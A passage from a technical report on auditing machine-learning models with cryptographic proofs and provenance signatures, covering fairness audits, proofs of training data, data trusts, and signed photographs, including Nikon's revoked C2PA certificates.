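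The log is also reliable evidence only if the customers are real and their queries are truthful. Franzese and colleagues assume that nobody colludes, that neither the company nor the auditor creates fake customers, and that customers do not lie in their queries. Suppose the lender approves 60% of men but only 400 of 1,000 women. If it could invent 500 women with excellent applications, its model would approve all of them, and the rate for women would become 900 out of 1,500, or 60%. The gap would disappear, even though the model made every decision in the log. Franzese and colleagues leave the honesty of queries to outside mechanisms, such as the legal penalties for lying on a loan application. These may deter a borrower from lying, but preventing the lender from inventing borrowers requires something else, such as an identity check by a party the lender does not control.

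Demographic parity suits this kind of audit because it needs only the decisions. Accuracy is harder to audit from a log because it depends on whether applicants repay. The auditor would have to wait, perhaps for years, to find out, and would never find out for applicants the lender turned down.

### Doing without a test set

Some designers try to avoid choosing test data. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each customer a certificate containing a distance. The certificate means that any applicant, whatever their race or sex, would get the same decision as the customer if their other details lie within that distance of the customer's. The company proves that it calculated the distance correctly from the committed model. On a dataset of German credit applicants, making a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average.

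The customer supplies the only input, so she knows it is genuine. But FairProof's certificate covers only applicants much like her, and it doesn't show whether the lender turns down most people in her group. A model that ignores race can still disadvantage a racial group through details correlated with race, such as a postcode. FairProof also provides no evidence before the model is in use.

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the test set with summary statistics. For each input, such as income, it uses the difference between the two groups' averages and how far individuals differ from their group's average. From these statistics and the model's parameters, it calculates an upper limit on the gap in decisions between the groups. The calculation never runs the model on a person's record, so the proof is fast, taking 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters.

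The verifier now has to trust the statistics instead of a dataset. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking them from a census bureau, which has no stake in the lender's audit. That makes them much harder to fake, but loan applicants differ from the population as a whole, so genuine census figures may not represent them. Alternatively, they suggest computing the statistics from a large private dataset and proving the computation. If the dataset belongs to the lender, the verifier again has to trust what the lender put in it.

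### A list, true answers and an honest auditor

Theorists have studied how little honest data a verifier needs. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) recounts how Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff formalised this question as PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification. An untrusted learner offers a model, and the verifier should accept it only if its error is close to the lowest that any model of a given type could achieve. This is more demanding than checking the error against a fixed limit, because a 5% error is poor if another model of that type could reach 1%. According to *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026), the aim is for the verifier to use fewer labelled examples than it would need to learn a good model alone. But the verifier still draws its own examples from the population, and the guarantee depends on them.

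An auditor who follows the commit-sample-prove protocol has to draw the test examples from a complete list, because a random sample resembles the list it comes from. If the regulator samples from the lender's shortened file, a bigger sample will only estimate the same misleading 95% more precisely. For many uses of AI, nobody has a complete list. For a chatbot, the closest thing is the developer's log of conversations, which the developer controls.

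The answers also have to be right. Suppose the lender's model has a true error of 5%, but 3% of the outcomes in the regulator's records are wrong, for reasons unrelated to the model. The model disagrees with the records when it is wrong and the record is right (4.85% of cases), or when it is right and the record is wrong (2.85%). Its measured error is therefore 7.7%, and it fails a test that allows 7%. A larger sample would make this unfair failure more likely.

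Producing correct answers can also take a lot of work. If a doctor needs five minutes to label a medical scan, 10,000 scans take more than 830 hours. An auditor could use a model to label them instead, but the answer key may then share the tested model's mistakes.

Luck and colleagues assume the auditor follows the protocol but may try to learn the developer's secrets. A corrupt auditor could send the developer the test cases before step 1, and neither the commitment nor the proof would reveal this. A hostile auditor could pick unusually hard cases.

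The parties can at least prevent the auditor from choosing the test cases. The auditor would commit to the whole list before the developer commits to the model. Each side would then contribute a secret random number, and the two numbers together would determine which entries to use. As long as at least one side picks its number at random and neither sees the other's number before choosing its own, neither can control the selection. This does not protect against an auditor who leaks the whole list, although a developer gains less from memorising a million loans than from memorising 10,000.

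### Using the same cases again

The developer sees the test cases in step 2, so they can't be used to test its next model. A lender that updates its model four times a year would need 40,000 new loans with known outcomes every year. Luck and colleagues conclude that a secure audit is unlikely if the test set is public and known, or if it is reused and the developer has learned a substantial part of it.

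The harm from reusing a test set depends on what the developer has learned about it. A developer that knows the questions and answers can score 100% with a lookup table, but one that knows only its scores can exploit little more than luck. For example, if 20 models each have a true error rate of 10%, the best score among them on a hidden set of 10,000 cases will overstate that model's accuracy by only about half a percentage point. A hidden test set can therefore be reused for many audits if the developer sees only the scores, and later models need a new one mainly after the questions leak.

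Luck and colleagues describe three ways to keep auditing. The auditor can regularly gather new cases or continuously check customers' queries, as OATH does. The auditor can also use secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another. The developer would then never see the questions, and the auditor would never see the model. Luck and colleagues leave comparing these options to future work. In all of them, someone has to keep unused test data away from the developer, which an outside custodian could do.

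Godinot and colleagues propose a partial form of secrecy for audits in which the company reports its model's answers without proving each one. In such an audit, a company that knows the test cases needs to falsify very few answers. With 400 cases split evenly between two groups, it can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing two answers. If the smaller group has only 40 cases, changing one answer is enough.

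In this protocol, the auditor and the company first agree on a much larger set of candidate inputs, say 2,000. The company records its model's answer to every candidate and commits to the answers. The auditor then downloads 400 of them by private information retrieval, which prevents the company from learning which ones it chose. Retrieving an answer from a one-gigabyte database took about 0.12 seconds. The auditor also plants a few check cases whose real answers it already knows, for example from querying the company's public service earlier, so it can detect whether the company altered any of those answers.

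In these calculations, hiding the sample often roughly doubled the chance of catching a dishonest company. The improvement arises because the company doesn't know which cases the auditor will draw, so it has to change more than 1% of the answers to be reasonably sure of passing. The larger number of candidates doesn't help by itself, because changing 1% of 2,000 answers instead of 1% of 400 makes a given check case no more likely to be among those changed. The calculations assume a number of changes that is enough to pass, but a shrewd company might manage with fewer, so the real improvement could be smaller. In one test on hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up about 8% of the candidates, the chance of detection stayed very low even with 50 check cases.

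The company also sees the whole candidate set before it answers, so a table covering all 2,000 candidates would pass unless a check case exposed it. Hiding the sample is therefore weaker than drawing it after the company commits to the model, but it requires far fewer resources and no change to the model. As in the other audits, the candidate set must be representative. Either side may propose it, and the other can ask for additions and deletions.

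Fresh test cases do not help with every claim. Confidential-DPproof, for example, is meant to show that a developer protected the people in its training data. The auditor cannot replace that data with a sample of its own, because the claim is about the records the developer used.

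## Proofs about what a model was trained on

No set of test cases can establish what a model was trained on. A novelist may want to know whether a developer used her book, and a bank may suspect that another company trained its model on the bank's stolen customer records. The developer chose the training data and usually keeps it secret.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called ZkAudit. The developer commits to its data, proves that training on that data produced its model, and then answers an auditor's questions about the data and the model.

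### From committed data to committed weights

A neural network learns through many small corrections to its weights, which make up most of its parameters. The training program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error, works out how much each weight contributed to it, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. ZkAudit proves every one of these corrections:

1. The developer commits to each training example separately and publishes the commitments in sorted order.
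2. A public source of random numbers fixes the order in which the training program will use the examples.
3. The developer starts from random weights or a public pretrained model, trains on one batch after another, and proves that it calculated each correction properly.
4. The developer publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. An auditor sends a question in the form of a program that takes the data and weights as inputs. The developer runs it and publishes the answer, with a proof that the program ran on the committed data and weights.

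Step 2 matters because a developer that can choose the order can make a model misbehave on particular inputs without anyone being able to detect it.

ZkAudit gives an auditor stronger evidence than a published list of training documents. A developer could train on 200 pirated books and leave them off such a list. With ZkAudit, the developer must also prove that training on the listed data produced the model's weights. It normally couldn't do this if it had left out the books, because training on them would have changed the weights. To hide the books, it would have to use them less directly.

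### What the proofs cost

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried ZkAudit on a small film recommender and on MobileNet v2, a compact image-recognition network. For the full-size version of MobileNet, proving one correction from one image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on how precisely the proof represented decimals. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Training needs high precision because rounding can wipe out small corrections. At the highest precision, the models were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones:

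| Task | Training images | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with ZkAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 skin diseases | 15,557 | 39.0% | 38.5% |
| 102 kinds of flower | 1,020 | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| 196 kinds of car | 8,144 | 50.4% | 49.8% |

Proving the training of an image model cost as little as $282 in rented computing, if the developer accepted a loss of up to one percentage point in accuracy. Audits cost extra. A copyright check on the flower images cost $108, or about ten cents per image. For the recommender, the auditor could check whether the platform was ranking a film lower than its own model implied. An estimate to within five percentage points cost $0.42, and one to within one point cost $10.59. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, involved training the recommender twice, with and without a change to one input or setting, to measure the effect.

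These are small models, and the costs grow quickly. At ten cents per item, a copyright check on a billion documents would cost $100 million. Kaizen, another 2024 system, produces proofs of 1.63 MB however long the training run is. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) reports that proving each training step takes 15 minutes for an image network with 10 million parameters, using 16 images per step. One pass through a standard set of 50,000 images would therefore take about a month, and the network is thousands of times smaller than a typical large language model.

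Proofs of training are closer to practical use for the kind of model a lender might have. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof of training for XGBoost, a method common in finance that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The proof starts from the finished trees and checks that every split was the best one available, rather than replaying the training, so the prover can work on many trees at once. The paper's version of XGBoost came within one percentage point of the ordinary version's accuracy.

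The proved statement is the three-line statement about accuracy with a different last line, *M* = Train(*D*). A lender that drops 2,000 difficult loans can therefore still prove that it trained correctly on the other 10,000. Melissaris and colleagues say that a client could use extra proofs about the data to verify that a developer used approved sources or excluded copyrighted material. A proof of exclusion would cover only the committed data.

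### What "no" means

ZkAudit's copyright check reduces each training image and the copyright holder's image to lists of numbers that describe their main features, then measures how far each training image's list is from the copyright holder's. A "no" means that no image in the committed dataset is closer to the work than a chosen limit, but the model may still have learned something from the work.

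The limit is hard to set because one that is too strict could let a developer pass with a cropped picture or a translated chapter, while one that is too loose would count a book review that quotes two paragraphs as a copy of the book. The auditor sees only the answer, so it can't judge the near misses itself. The developer and the auditor would have to agree on the features and the limit beforehand, ideally after trying them on public examples.

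A "yes" is stronger evidence, because it shows that a similar item is in the dataset and that the training program used it. This helps a developer show that it used particular data, such as examples of a model refusing dangerous requests. But the proof doesn't show that the model learned to refuse. Showing that takes a separate test.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit does not protect against manipulated data. For an audit of a social network, they say the auditor must also be convinced that the input data is valid, and they suggest adding proofs that the company ran its database queries correctly. These proofs would show that the records came from a particular database, but the company decides what goes into that database.

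### Influences that are not on the list

The most obvious indirect route is through the weights that training starts from. ZkAudit's flower classifier learned 102 kinds of flower from ten pictures of each, which would be very hard for a network that started with random weights. The researchers instead fine-tuned networks already trained to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures. The copyright check covered only the 1,020 flower images, not the ImageNet photographs. The auditor knows which public model the developer started from, but the makers of many public language models have never published their training data.

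A model can also learn from data indirectly, through another model's outputs. Suppose a developer has an older model that was trained on the novelist's book. The developer uses it to generate 10,000 scenes in the book's style, then trains a new model on them from random weights. The developer can honestly commit to the 10,000 scenes and prove every training step. The copyright check may well find nothing close to the book, even though the new model has learned from it. Labels can also pass on what the older model learned, though to a lesser extent, for example if it marks a million sentences as well or badly written. To trace such influences, an auditor would need to know which model produced each item, what data that model was trained on, and the same for any earlier models that produced that data.

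Earlier training runs also influence the final model. A developer may train 100 versions with different settings, keep the one that does best on a private set of questions, and prove only that run. The questions then influence the final weights even though they aren't in the training data. This influence is limited, because a choice among 100 versions carries at most log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits of information.

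Choosing the documents can have a much larger effect. If a developer uses the pirated books to build a filter that decides which of a million web pages to keep, its decisions can carry up to a million bits of information about the books. The committed dataset would contain the pages that most resemble the books, but not the books themselves. A proof of training doesn't cover how the developer selected the data.

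An auditor can close some of these routes by requiring random starting weights, or by asking the developer to commit to the filter and the data behind it. These demands are reasonable for a lender's decision trees, which need no pretrained model, but much harder to meet for a language model, because developers routinely use old models to build new ones.

### Different data, same weights

Thudi and others showed in 2022 that different datasets can lead to the same weights. A model with a single weight *w* shows how this can happen. Suppose training tries to minimise the squared distance between *w* and the examples in a batch. Each correction is then proportional to

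*w* − (average of the batch).

The batches {2, 4} and {3, 3} have the same average, so from the same starting point they produce the same value of *w* at every step. Nobody can tell from the weights which batch the developer used. In a large network, a forger has to find other examples whose combined correction is close enough to the original.

This undermines claims about what a developer did in the past. Suppose a developer says that it never trained on a particular novel, or that it deleted a patient's record and retrained the model. Neither the weights nor a plausible record of training on other data that ends at the same weights can show whether this is true. Likewise, an accuser can't prove that the developer used the novel by showing only that training on it could have produced the weights.

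The result does not contradict ZkAudit's narrower claim that training on the committed data by the stated steps produces the final weights. ZkAudit also makes forgery harder because it sets the order of the examples only after the developer has committed to them, so a forger would have to choose substitute examples without knowing when the training program would use them.

### Statistical tests of a training record

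Before anyone could prove the training of even a modest neural network in zero knowledge, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to check training data with statistics. They considered cryptographic proofs impractically slow for large models. They defined a "proof of training data" as a procedure with two properties:

- If the developer reports its dataset truthfully, the verifier accepts with high probability.
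- If the developer reports any other dataset, the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever feasible computation the developer uses to deceive it.

Choi and colleagues presented their tests as a starting point and did not claim that they met this definition. The developer gives the verifier its data, its code and a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), so it has to trust the verifier to keep them secret. A hash of the whole dataset, together with a 32-bit number that the developer picks, fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one letter in one document would change both.

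The test for missing data relies on a model's short-term memory. Just after training on a passage, a model predicts it unusually well, and the effect then fades. For a passage *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the memorisation score is

*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average error on passages held out of training) − (error on *d*).

The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on *d*. If the developer lists passages but does not train on them, the scores for those passages should change about as much as the scores for held-out passages.

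The verifier can use this to put an upper bound on how much of a segment is missing. It first finds the 10th percentile of the changes among held-out passages. Suppose only 1% of the passages that the model trained on fall below that level. If the developer skipped half the passages in a segment, the share below it would be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%. The verifier divides 5.5% by 10% and concludes that at most about 55% of the segment is missing. A high bound doesn't prove that anything is missing, but the verifier can use it to decide which segments to examine more closely.

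This test does not work for added data, because the verifier cannot score passages it doesn't know about. Instead, the verifier can retrain from one checkpoint on only the listed data and check whether the resulting weights are close to the next checkpoint. Added data also tends to move the weights further than usual, which can help the verifier find a suspicious segment.

Choi and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. Using 1% of the data, the first test could distinguish an honest segment from one with as little as 5% of its data missing. When they added computer code to one segment, increasing its data by 5%, the weights moved suspiciously far, and retraining the segment confirmed the addition. The new tests would increase the computation needed for training by about 1.3%, not counting any retraining.

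The verifier can retrain only a few segments. If a developer adds data to nine of the 18 segments and the verifier retrains four at random, it will miss all nine only about 4% of the time. If the developer adds data to just one segment, the verifier will miss it 78% of the time, unless unusual movement in the weights reveals the addition. A developer can suppress that movement by removing as much listed data as it adds, although the memory test may then detect the removal.

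The tests also miss small additions to a large training set, such as a single novel, so Choi and colleagues say the tests cannot yet detect copyright violations. The tests can also miss small direct edits to the weights, and they might miss changes that the developer disguises with a false learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each correction). The method does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because nobody can fix that data in advance. This exclusion matters more now than in 2023, because reinforcement learning has become a large part of language model training.

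ZkAudit and Kaizen use the cryptographic approach that Choi and colleagues had set aside. By proving every correction made during training, they can show that the training data didn't include even one extra book, but only for much smaller models. Choi and colleagues found the memory effect in models with up to a billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger ones. An auditor of a large language model can therefore get rough evidence about bulk data with a manageable amount of computation, but can't yet prove whether a single book was included.

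### A hospital signs the dataset

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) uses an outside authority, such as a hospital, to vouch for the data. The hospital builds a hash tree over a dataset and signs a short description containing the tree's root, an identifier, and attributes such as "cancer" and "female". A company fine-tunes a language model on the dataset. When a doctor asks a question, the company returns an answer and a proof meant to tie that answer to the signed dataset.

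The proof has four parts, which show that

1. the hospital's signature on the committed description is valid;
2. for every layer of the network, the committed difference equals the new weights minus the old ones;
3. the company correctly multiplied each difference by a list of pseudorandom numbers, which it derived from the random values in its own commitments to the signature and description;
4. a published hash combines the commitment to the description, the doctor's question and the answer.

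Namazi and colleagues say this gives statistical assurance that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the signed data. The four parts do not support that claim, because none of them calculates how training on the hospital's records would change the weights. Suppose the old weights are (2, 5), the new weights are (3, 1) and the pseudorandom numbers are (7, 2). The difference in weights is (1, −4), and its dot product with the pseudorandom numbers is 7 × 1 + 2 × (−4) = −1. The company can do this calculation for any new weights, including ones it got by training on an internet forum. If it also has a properly signed description from the hospital, all four parts pass.

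The formal soundness theorem has the same gap. It covers a company that uses a description the hospital never signed, but not a company that has a signed description and trains on other data. Part 4 also does not show that the model produced the answer, since the company can hash any text. Namazi and colleagues leave correct training and correct answers to other proof systems, and suggest combining ZKPROV with Kaizen to prove correct training.

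That combination would be much stronger. If the company proved that training on the dataset under the signed root had produced the new weights, the hospital's signature would apply to the data behind the fine-tuning. It still would not apply to the original model, which in the experiments was Llama 3.1 8B. That model had already been trained on a vast amount of other text before Namazi and colleagues fine-tuned it on 800 biomedical questions.

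The signature shows that the hospital approved this dataset under this description. Namazi and colleagues assume that the hospital is honest and approves only genuine data. The signature alone does not show that the diagnoses are right or that no patient is missing.

The speed of ZKPROV is also uncertain. Namazi and colleagues report proof times of 0.8 to 1.5 seconds in one comparison and about 122 seconds in another. They also give identical times for adding layers and for adding datasets, which suggests that at least one set of times is wrong.

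### One signature per person

Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record. They were considering Confidential-DPproof, whose privacy guarantee fails if the developer copies someone's record many times. The guarantee is a form of differential privacy, which in its simplest version means that removing a record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, that limit is about 1.1, so an observer can learn very little about a person from a model trained on one copy of their record. If the developer includes 50 copies, removing all of them could change the probability by a factor of up to e^(50 × 0.1), or about 148, so the person has hardly any protection.

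Under this proposal, everyone in the dataset would have their own signing key. The developer would prove that each record carries a valid signature and that no two records use the same key, without revealing whose records they are. This would prevent the developer from including Ana 50 times or inventing a record for a person whose key it does not control.

Someone would have to ensure that each person had only one key. Otherwise, the developer could create 50 keys and use them to sign 50 copies of Ana's record. A national identity system or a bank could issue the keys, but the auditor would have to trust the issuer. People would also need a way to replace lost keys without getting a second entry. Existing datasets don't have these signatures. Luck and colleagues leave an efficient design, and a proof that it resists other kinds of forged data, to future work.

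Ana's signature shows that she approved the record, but not that it is true. She may know her own address, but she can't vouch for a laboratory's measurement of her blood. For many records, the best evidence would be two signatures, one from the person and one from the institution that made the measurement. Even with both signatures, a developer could still leave Ana's record out of the training data.

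### A bank looks for its stolen records

Sharma examines a dispute between a data owner and a model developer. A bank licenses customer data to a financial technology company for credit scoring. After a data breach, the bank suspects that the company has also trained a model on records it had no permission to use. To convince an auditor, the bank would normally have to hand over its customers' records, which might break European data protection law.

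An ordinary proof of training would not help the bank. As Sharma points out, a company can commit to a stolen dataset and truthfully prove that it trained on it. Sharma's protocol therefore adds a comparison with the bank's own list:

1. Before the training, the bank publishes a dated commitment to its records.
2. The company publishes a commitment to each of its training records and proves every step of the training.
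3. For each of the company's commitments, the bank proves that the record is on its own list or that it is not.
4. The auditor checks all the proofs without seeing any records.

Sharma tested the protocol on credit card data from a Taiwanese bank, with two simple kinds of model. The bank and the company each had 4,096 records, and they shared between 5% and 100% of them. The auditor identified every shared record and did not flag any others. Checking that a record was on the list took about 4.5 milliseconds, and checking that it was absent took about 11.5, so checking 4,096 absent records would take less than a minute. However, all the participants in this test were honest, and nobody tried to forge a proof.

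The company makes two sets of commitments to its data table. One set covers the columns and supports the proof of training, and the other covers the rows and supports the comparison with the bank's list. Nothing in the protocol forces the two sets to contain the same data, so a dishonest company could train on stolen records in the column commitments and put harmless records in the row commitments. Sharma describes this gap and calls closing it the highest priority for future work.

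The comparison also finds only exact matches. A company that slightly changed one field in every stolen record could still prove that none of its records were on the bank's list. A match would not establish theft, because the company had a licence for some of the data. The bank would need separate commitments for the records it had licensed and the ones it had not.

The bank could instead query the finished model for signs that it memorized particular customers' records. Sharma explains that such tests make weak evidence in court because, without a comparison model that wasn't trained on the records, nobody can say how often an innocent company's model would get the same score. Fake customers planted in the data could give clearer evidence, but only if the bank had added them before the theft.

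### A public data trust

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national data trust that would collect training data and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. A board would manage the data on behalf of the public. The trust would gather web pages itself, work with platforms whose users opted in, and record its reasons for leaving material out. Developers who joined would promise to train only on the trust's data.

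To check that promise, Chan and colleagues would plant examples in the data that teach a model to give secret responses to secret inputs. They call these "digital signatures", although they are not cryptographic. Changing 0.01% of a set of captioned images can be enough to make a model give a chosen caption. But a model that gives the planted responses may also have been trained on other data. To detect that, the trust would retrain selected segments, much as Choi and colleagues do. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that no version of this method has a formal security guarantee.

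A trust could be more useful when combined with a proof of training. The trust would sign a commitment to the whole dataset, and the developer would prove that it started from random weights and trained on exactly that dataset. The developer then could not start from a pretrained model, add synthetic text or filter the documents. It could still choose the training settings, but these can carry only a little information. The novelist could also ask the trust whether her book was in the dataset. The trust could look for excerpts and translations, which an auditor who sees only the result of a similarity check cannot do.

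The trust would need to be honest, and Chan and colleagues worry that it might not be. Companies might lobby or bribe its board, and a government might press it to remove inconvenient facts. In either case, the signature on the altered dataset would still be valid. Chan and colleagues suggest funding the trust partly from the developers' payments, to make it less dependent on the government. But this would also give the trust a financial reason to keep popular books in the dataset, even when their authors objected.

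Developers of large language models also want data that a trust may not have. Some developers hold private emails and search records, which the trust could get only if users agreed or the law required it. Chan and colleagues also expected the trust to lose bargaining power as models became better at producing training data. A developer that relies on synthetic text and reinforcement learning could not promise to use only the trust's dataset without giving up much of its usual training.

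A smaller, single-purpose trust is more realistic. If a credit bureau signed a complete list of a country's loans, a lender could use ZKBoost to prove that it had trained its decision trees on that list and nothing else. The bureau already collects such records and does not profit when one lender's model looks good. Vouching for the contents of the web would be much harder. A trust could sign a copy of every page its software downloaded, but it would not know who had written each page or whether a photograph on it was real.

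## Photographs, web pages and prompts signed at the source

A proof of inference shows that a committed model gave a particular output on a particular input. With one, a loan applicant can check that the lender used the model it had registered, and not a cheaper or harsher one. The lender publishes a commitment *a* to the model and a commitment *c* to the prompt. It then proves that it knows a model *M*, a prompt *x* and random numbers *r* and *s* for which

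1. Commit(*M*; *r*) = *a*
2. Commit(*x*; *s*) = *c*
3. *M*(*x*) = *y*

Line 3 ties the output *y* to the prompt. None of the lines shows that a person wrote the prompt, that a camera recorded its contents, or that a website sent it.

### A loan decision from a pasted bank statement

Suppose Elena asks for a loan with instalments of $400 a month. The lender tells a language model to approve her if her average monthly pay, minus her existing loan repayments, is at least six times the instalment, or $2,400. Elena pastes in the text of her last three bank statements. They show pay of $2,800 a month and repayments of $600 a month to another lender. That leaves $2,200, so the model should decline.

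If Elena changes one month's pay to $3,800, her average rises to $3,133. She has $2,533 left after the repayments, and the model approves. If she deletes the repayments instead, she has $2,800, and the model also approves. In both cases the lender can prove that the model followed its instructions on the text it received.

The lender can cheat too, because it assembles the prompt:

| Part of the prompt | Invented | Edited | Left out |
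|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's instructions | After a complaint, an employee writes a rule that did not exist at the time | Someone changes "six times" to "eight times" | The copy that Elena receives omits a rule about postcodes |
| Elena's bank statements | Elena makes up a whole account | Elena raises one month's pay | Elena deletes her loan repayments |
| A credit bureau's reply | The lender makes up a missed payment | The lender changes the date of an old debt | The lender drops the line saying that Elena paid the debt off |

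If the model chooses its words partly at random, the random seed is another input. Suppose the model would approve a certain application in 90% of runs. A lender that wanted a refusal could run the model with 20 different seeds, which would give it about an 88% chance of at least one refusal, and then prove only a run that refused.

Elena can protect herself against some of this by sending an auditor a hash of her statements when she applies, as customers do in the OATH fairness audit. The lender then can't replace the statements. But a hash doesn't show whether a statement is genuine, so the lender needs evidence from the source of the data.

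### Cameras that sign their pictures

Photography has the most developed system for signing data at its source. A camera can sign each picture at capture with a secret key stored inside it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The usual format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose standard lets a file carry a signed history. The camera signs a hash of the picture together with details such as the date, and the maker certifies the camera's key. If the photographer later brightens the picture, compatible editing software adds the change to the history and signs again. If someone alters a pixel without updating the history, the hash no longer matches.

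A missing history is weak evidence of forgery, since most cameras don't make one and anyone can strip it from a file.

C2PA cameras are on sale. Sony charges $24.99 a year for its *Camera Authenticity Solution* licence, which makes supported cameras sign still images. As of December 2026 it did not cover video.

### Nikon revokes its certificates

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released new software for its Z6III camera, which it announced as its first product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service. Nikon aimed this C2PA signing service mainly at media organisations and creators. Nikon says the signed record includes the date, the time and the camera used.

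Nikon's C2PA service for the Z6III lasted about a week. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes an email in which Nikon told users that it had confirmed a technical issue on 4 September and had suspended the service. The camera could sign picture data that had not come from its own sensor. Adam Horshack, the photographer who found the flaw, first obtained a valid signature on an image from a camera that had no certificate. He later got the Z6III to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. That signature was also valid, and Horshack obtained it without breaking any cryptography or extracting the key.

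Nikon then invalidated every certificate it had issued since the launch. It told users by email that the credentials on their images "cannot be used as proof of provenance". This hurt honest photographers, but Nikon had little choice. If a key leaks on a known date, a company can keep accepting pictures with a trustworthy timestamp from before then. The Z6III's flaw had been there since the service's first day, so Nikon could not use a cutoff date to separate good signatures from bad ones.

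Revocation also worked badly in practice. The suspension stopped new users from getting certificates, but existing users could keep signing as long as they did not connect their cameras to Nikon's online service. The available checking tools could look for revoked certificates but did not do so by default. When Horshack switched the check on, the fake images failed. But Nikon could not fix checking software written by others, and Horshack had also shown, as heise online's *Photo news* reported, that other checking sites were still accepting the images.

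Nikon promised to announce when the service would resume. Almost a year later, in August 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted that the service was still disabled.

### Signing in the sensor

The Z6III's software handled each picture between capture and signing. Apple (2026) criticises C2PA-based systems for this reason, arguing that an intruder can alter the picture before the device signs it, and that the viewer cannot detect a failure at any later step in the editing chain. Apple sells a competing system, but the Nikon case supports its first claim.

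In Apple's system, which it introduced on the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026, the sensor itself signs the raw pixels before the phone's operating system receives them. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, describes the steps:

1. On the factory line, each sensor generates its own secret key, which never leaves it. Apple certifies only the public half.
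2. The photographer chooses a special mode, which restarts the sensor in a state where it cannot alter the pixels.
3. The sensor signs the raw data, and the phone's security chip signs details that come from elsewhere, such as the zoom.
4. If the photographer wants a shareable version, Apple's servers check the signatures, do the minimum processing needed to make the picture viewable, and sign the result.

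A sensor that signs only its own pixels would not have signed Horshack's picture of a pug, which came from a file. Apple also scores the raw data for the physical traits it expects from its sensors, and can revoke all the pictures from a sensor that looks suspicious. All finished pictures carry the same Apple signature, so an outsider cannot link two of them to one phone, which matters to someone photographing soldiers at a checkpoint.

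The time of capture comes as a range. The phone fetches a signed timestamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average, and fetches another after the photograph. If the last timestamp before the picture is from 14:00 and the next is from 14:09, the photographer took it between those times. Someone who was out of network coverage for three days might be able to prove only that the picture dates from those three days.

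### Proving that only permitted edits were made

Newspapers crop pictures and blur the faces of bystanders. Publishing the signed original would reveal those faces, but the edited picture no longer matches the camera's signature. Under C2PA, the editing software signs the new version, so viewers have to trust the software and whoever controls its key.

Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *ZK-IMG*, replace that trust with a proof. The camera signs a hash of the original picture. The photographer publishes the hash, the signature and the edited picture, and proves in zero knowledge that

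- the photographer knows an original with that hash;
- a stated edit, such as a particular crop, turns that original into the published picture.

ZK-IMG covers cropping, rotating, resizing, blacking out, blurring, sharpening, and changes of contrast and colour. If a series of edits is too long for one proof, the photographer splits the series across several proofs and publishes only a hash of each intermediate picture. The output hash of one proof must equal the input hash of the next, so nobody can insert an extra edit between them.

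Kang and colleagues tested proofs of photo edits on pictures of 1,280 by 720 pixels, using a rented machine with 64 virtual processor cores. Proving a crop took 328 seconds and 71 GB of memory. The cheapest edits cost about 28 cents to prove. Proving the crop without the hash took 7.8 seconds, so nearly all the time went into recomputing the hash inside the proof. Viewers could check any of the proofs in eight milliseconds or less. A 12-megapixel photograph has 13 times as many pixels, so proving a crop of one would take over an hour if the time grew in proportion, though proof systems have become much faster since 2022.

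Kang and colleagues say that the published hash reveals nothing about the original, but the hash doesn't include the random number that protects a commitment from guessing. Random noise in a photograph makes the exact pixels under a black box practically impossible to guess. But in a clean digital image of a document, the box might hide a four-digit number in a known typeface, which a computer could find by trying all 10,000 possibilities.

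A permitted edit can also mislead. Elena could photograph her bank statement with a signing camera and crop the picture just above the loan repayments. ZK-IMG would correctly prove that she had only cropped it. A lender that accepted such pictures would need its own list of permitted edits, which might let her black out her account number but not remove any rows.

### A signed photograph of a fake

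Elena could also print a forged statement and photograph it. The signature would be valid because the sensor did record that sheet of paper. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could take a signed picture of a deepfake or arrange a misleading scene in front of the lens, and they suggest recording depth to make this harder. Sony's cameras now record depth information that helps distinguish a three-dimensional subject from a flat image on a screen. Gregory notes that Apple's white paper does not specify whether its fraud checks look for photographs of screens.

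Depth data helps a news editor tell a photograph of a real street from a photograph of a flat picture of one. It does not help the lender, because a real bank statement is as flat as a forged one. It also would not expose actors in a staged scene. Sony states that its verification covers how a photograph was made, not whether the claims about it are true.

For a bank statement, a signature from the bank is better evidence than a photograph, because the record began on the bank's computers.

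### Why an encrypted web session proves nothing to others

When Elena logs in to her bank, her browser connects using Transport Layer Security (TLS). *PDFS* (Guarnizo and Szalachowski, 2018) points out that TLS protects the two parties to a conversation but was never meant to let either prove to a third party what the other had sent.

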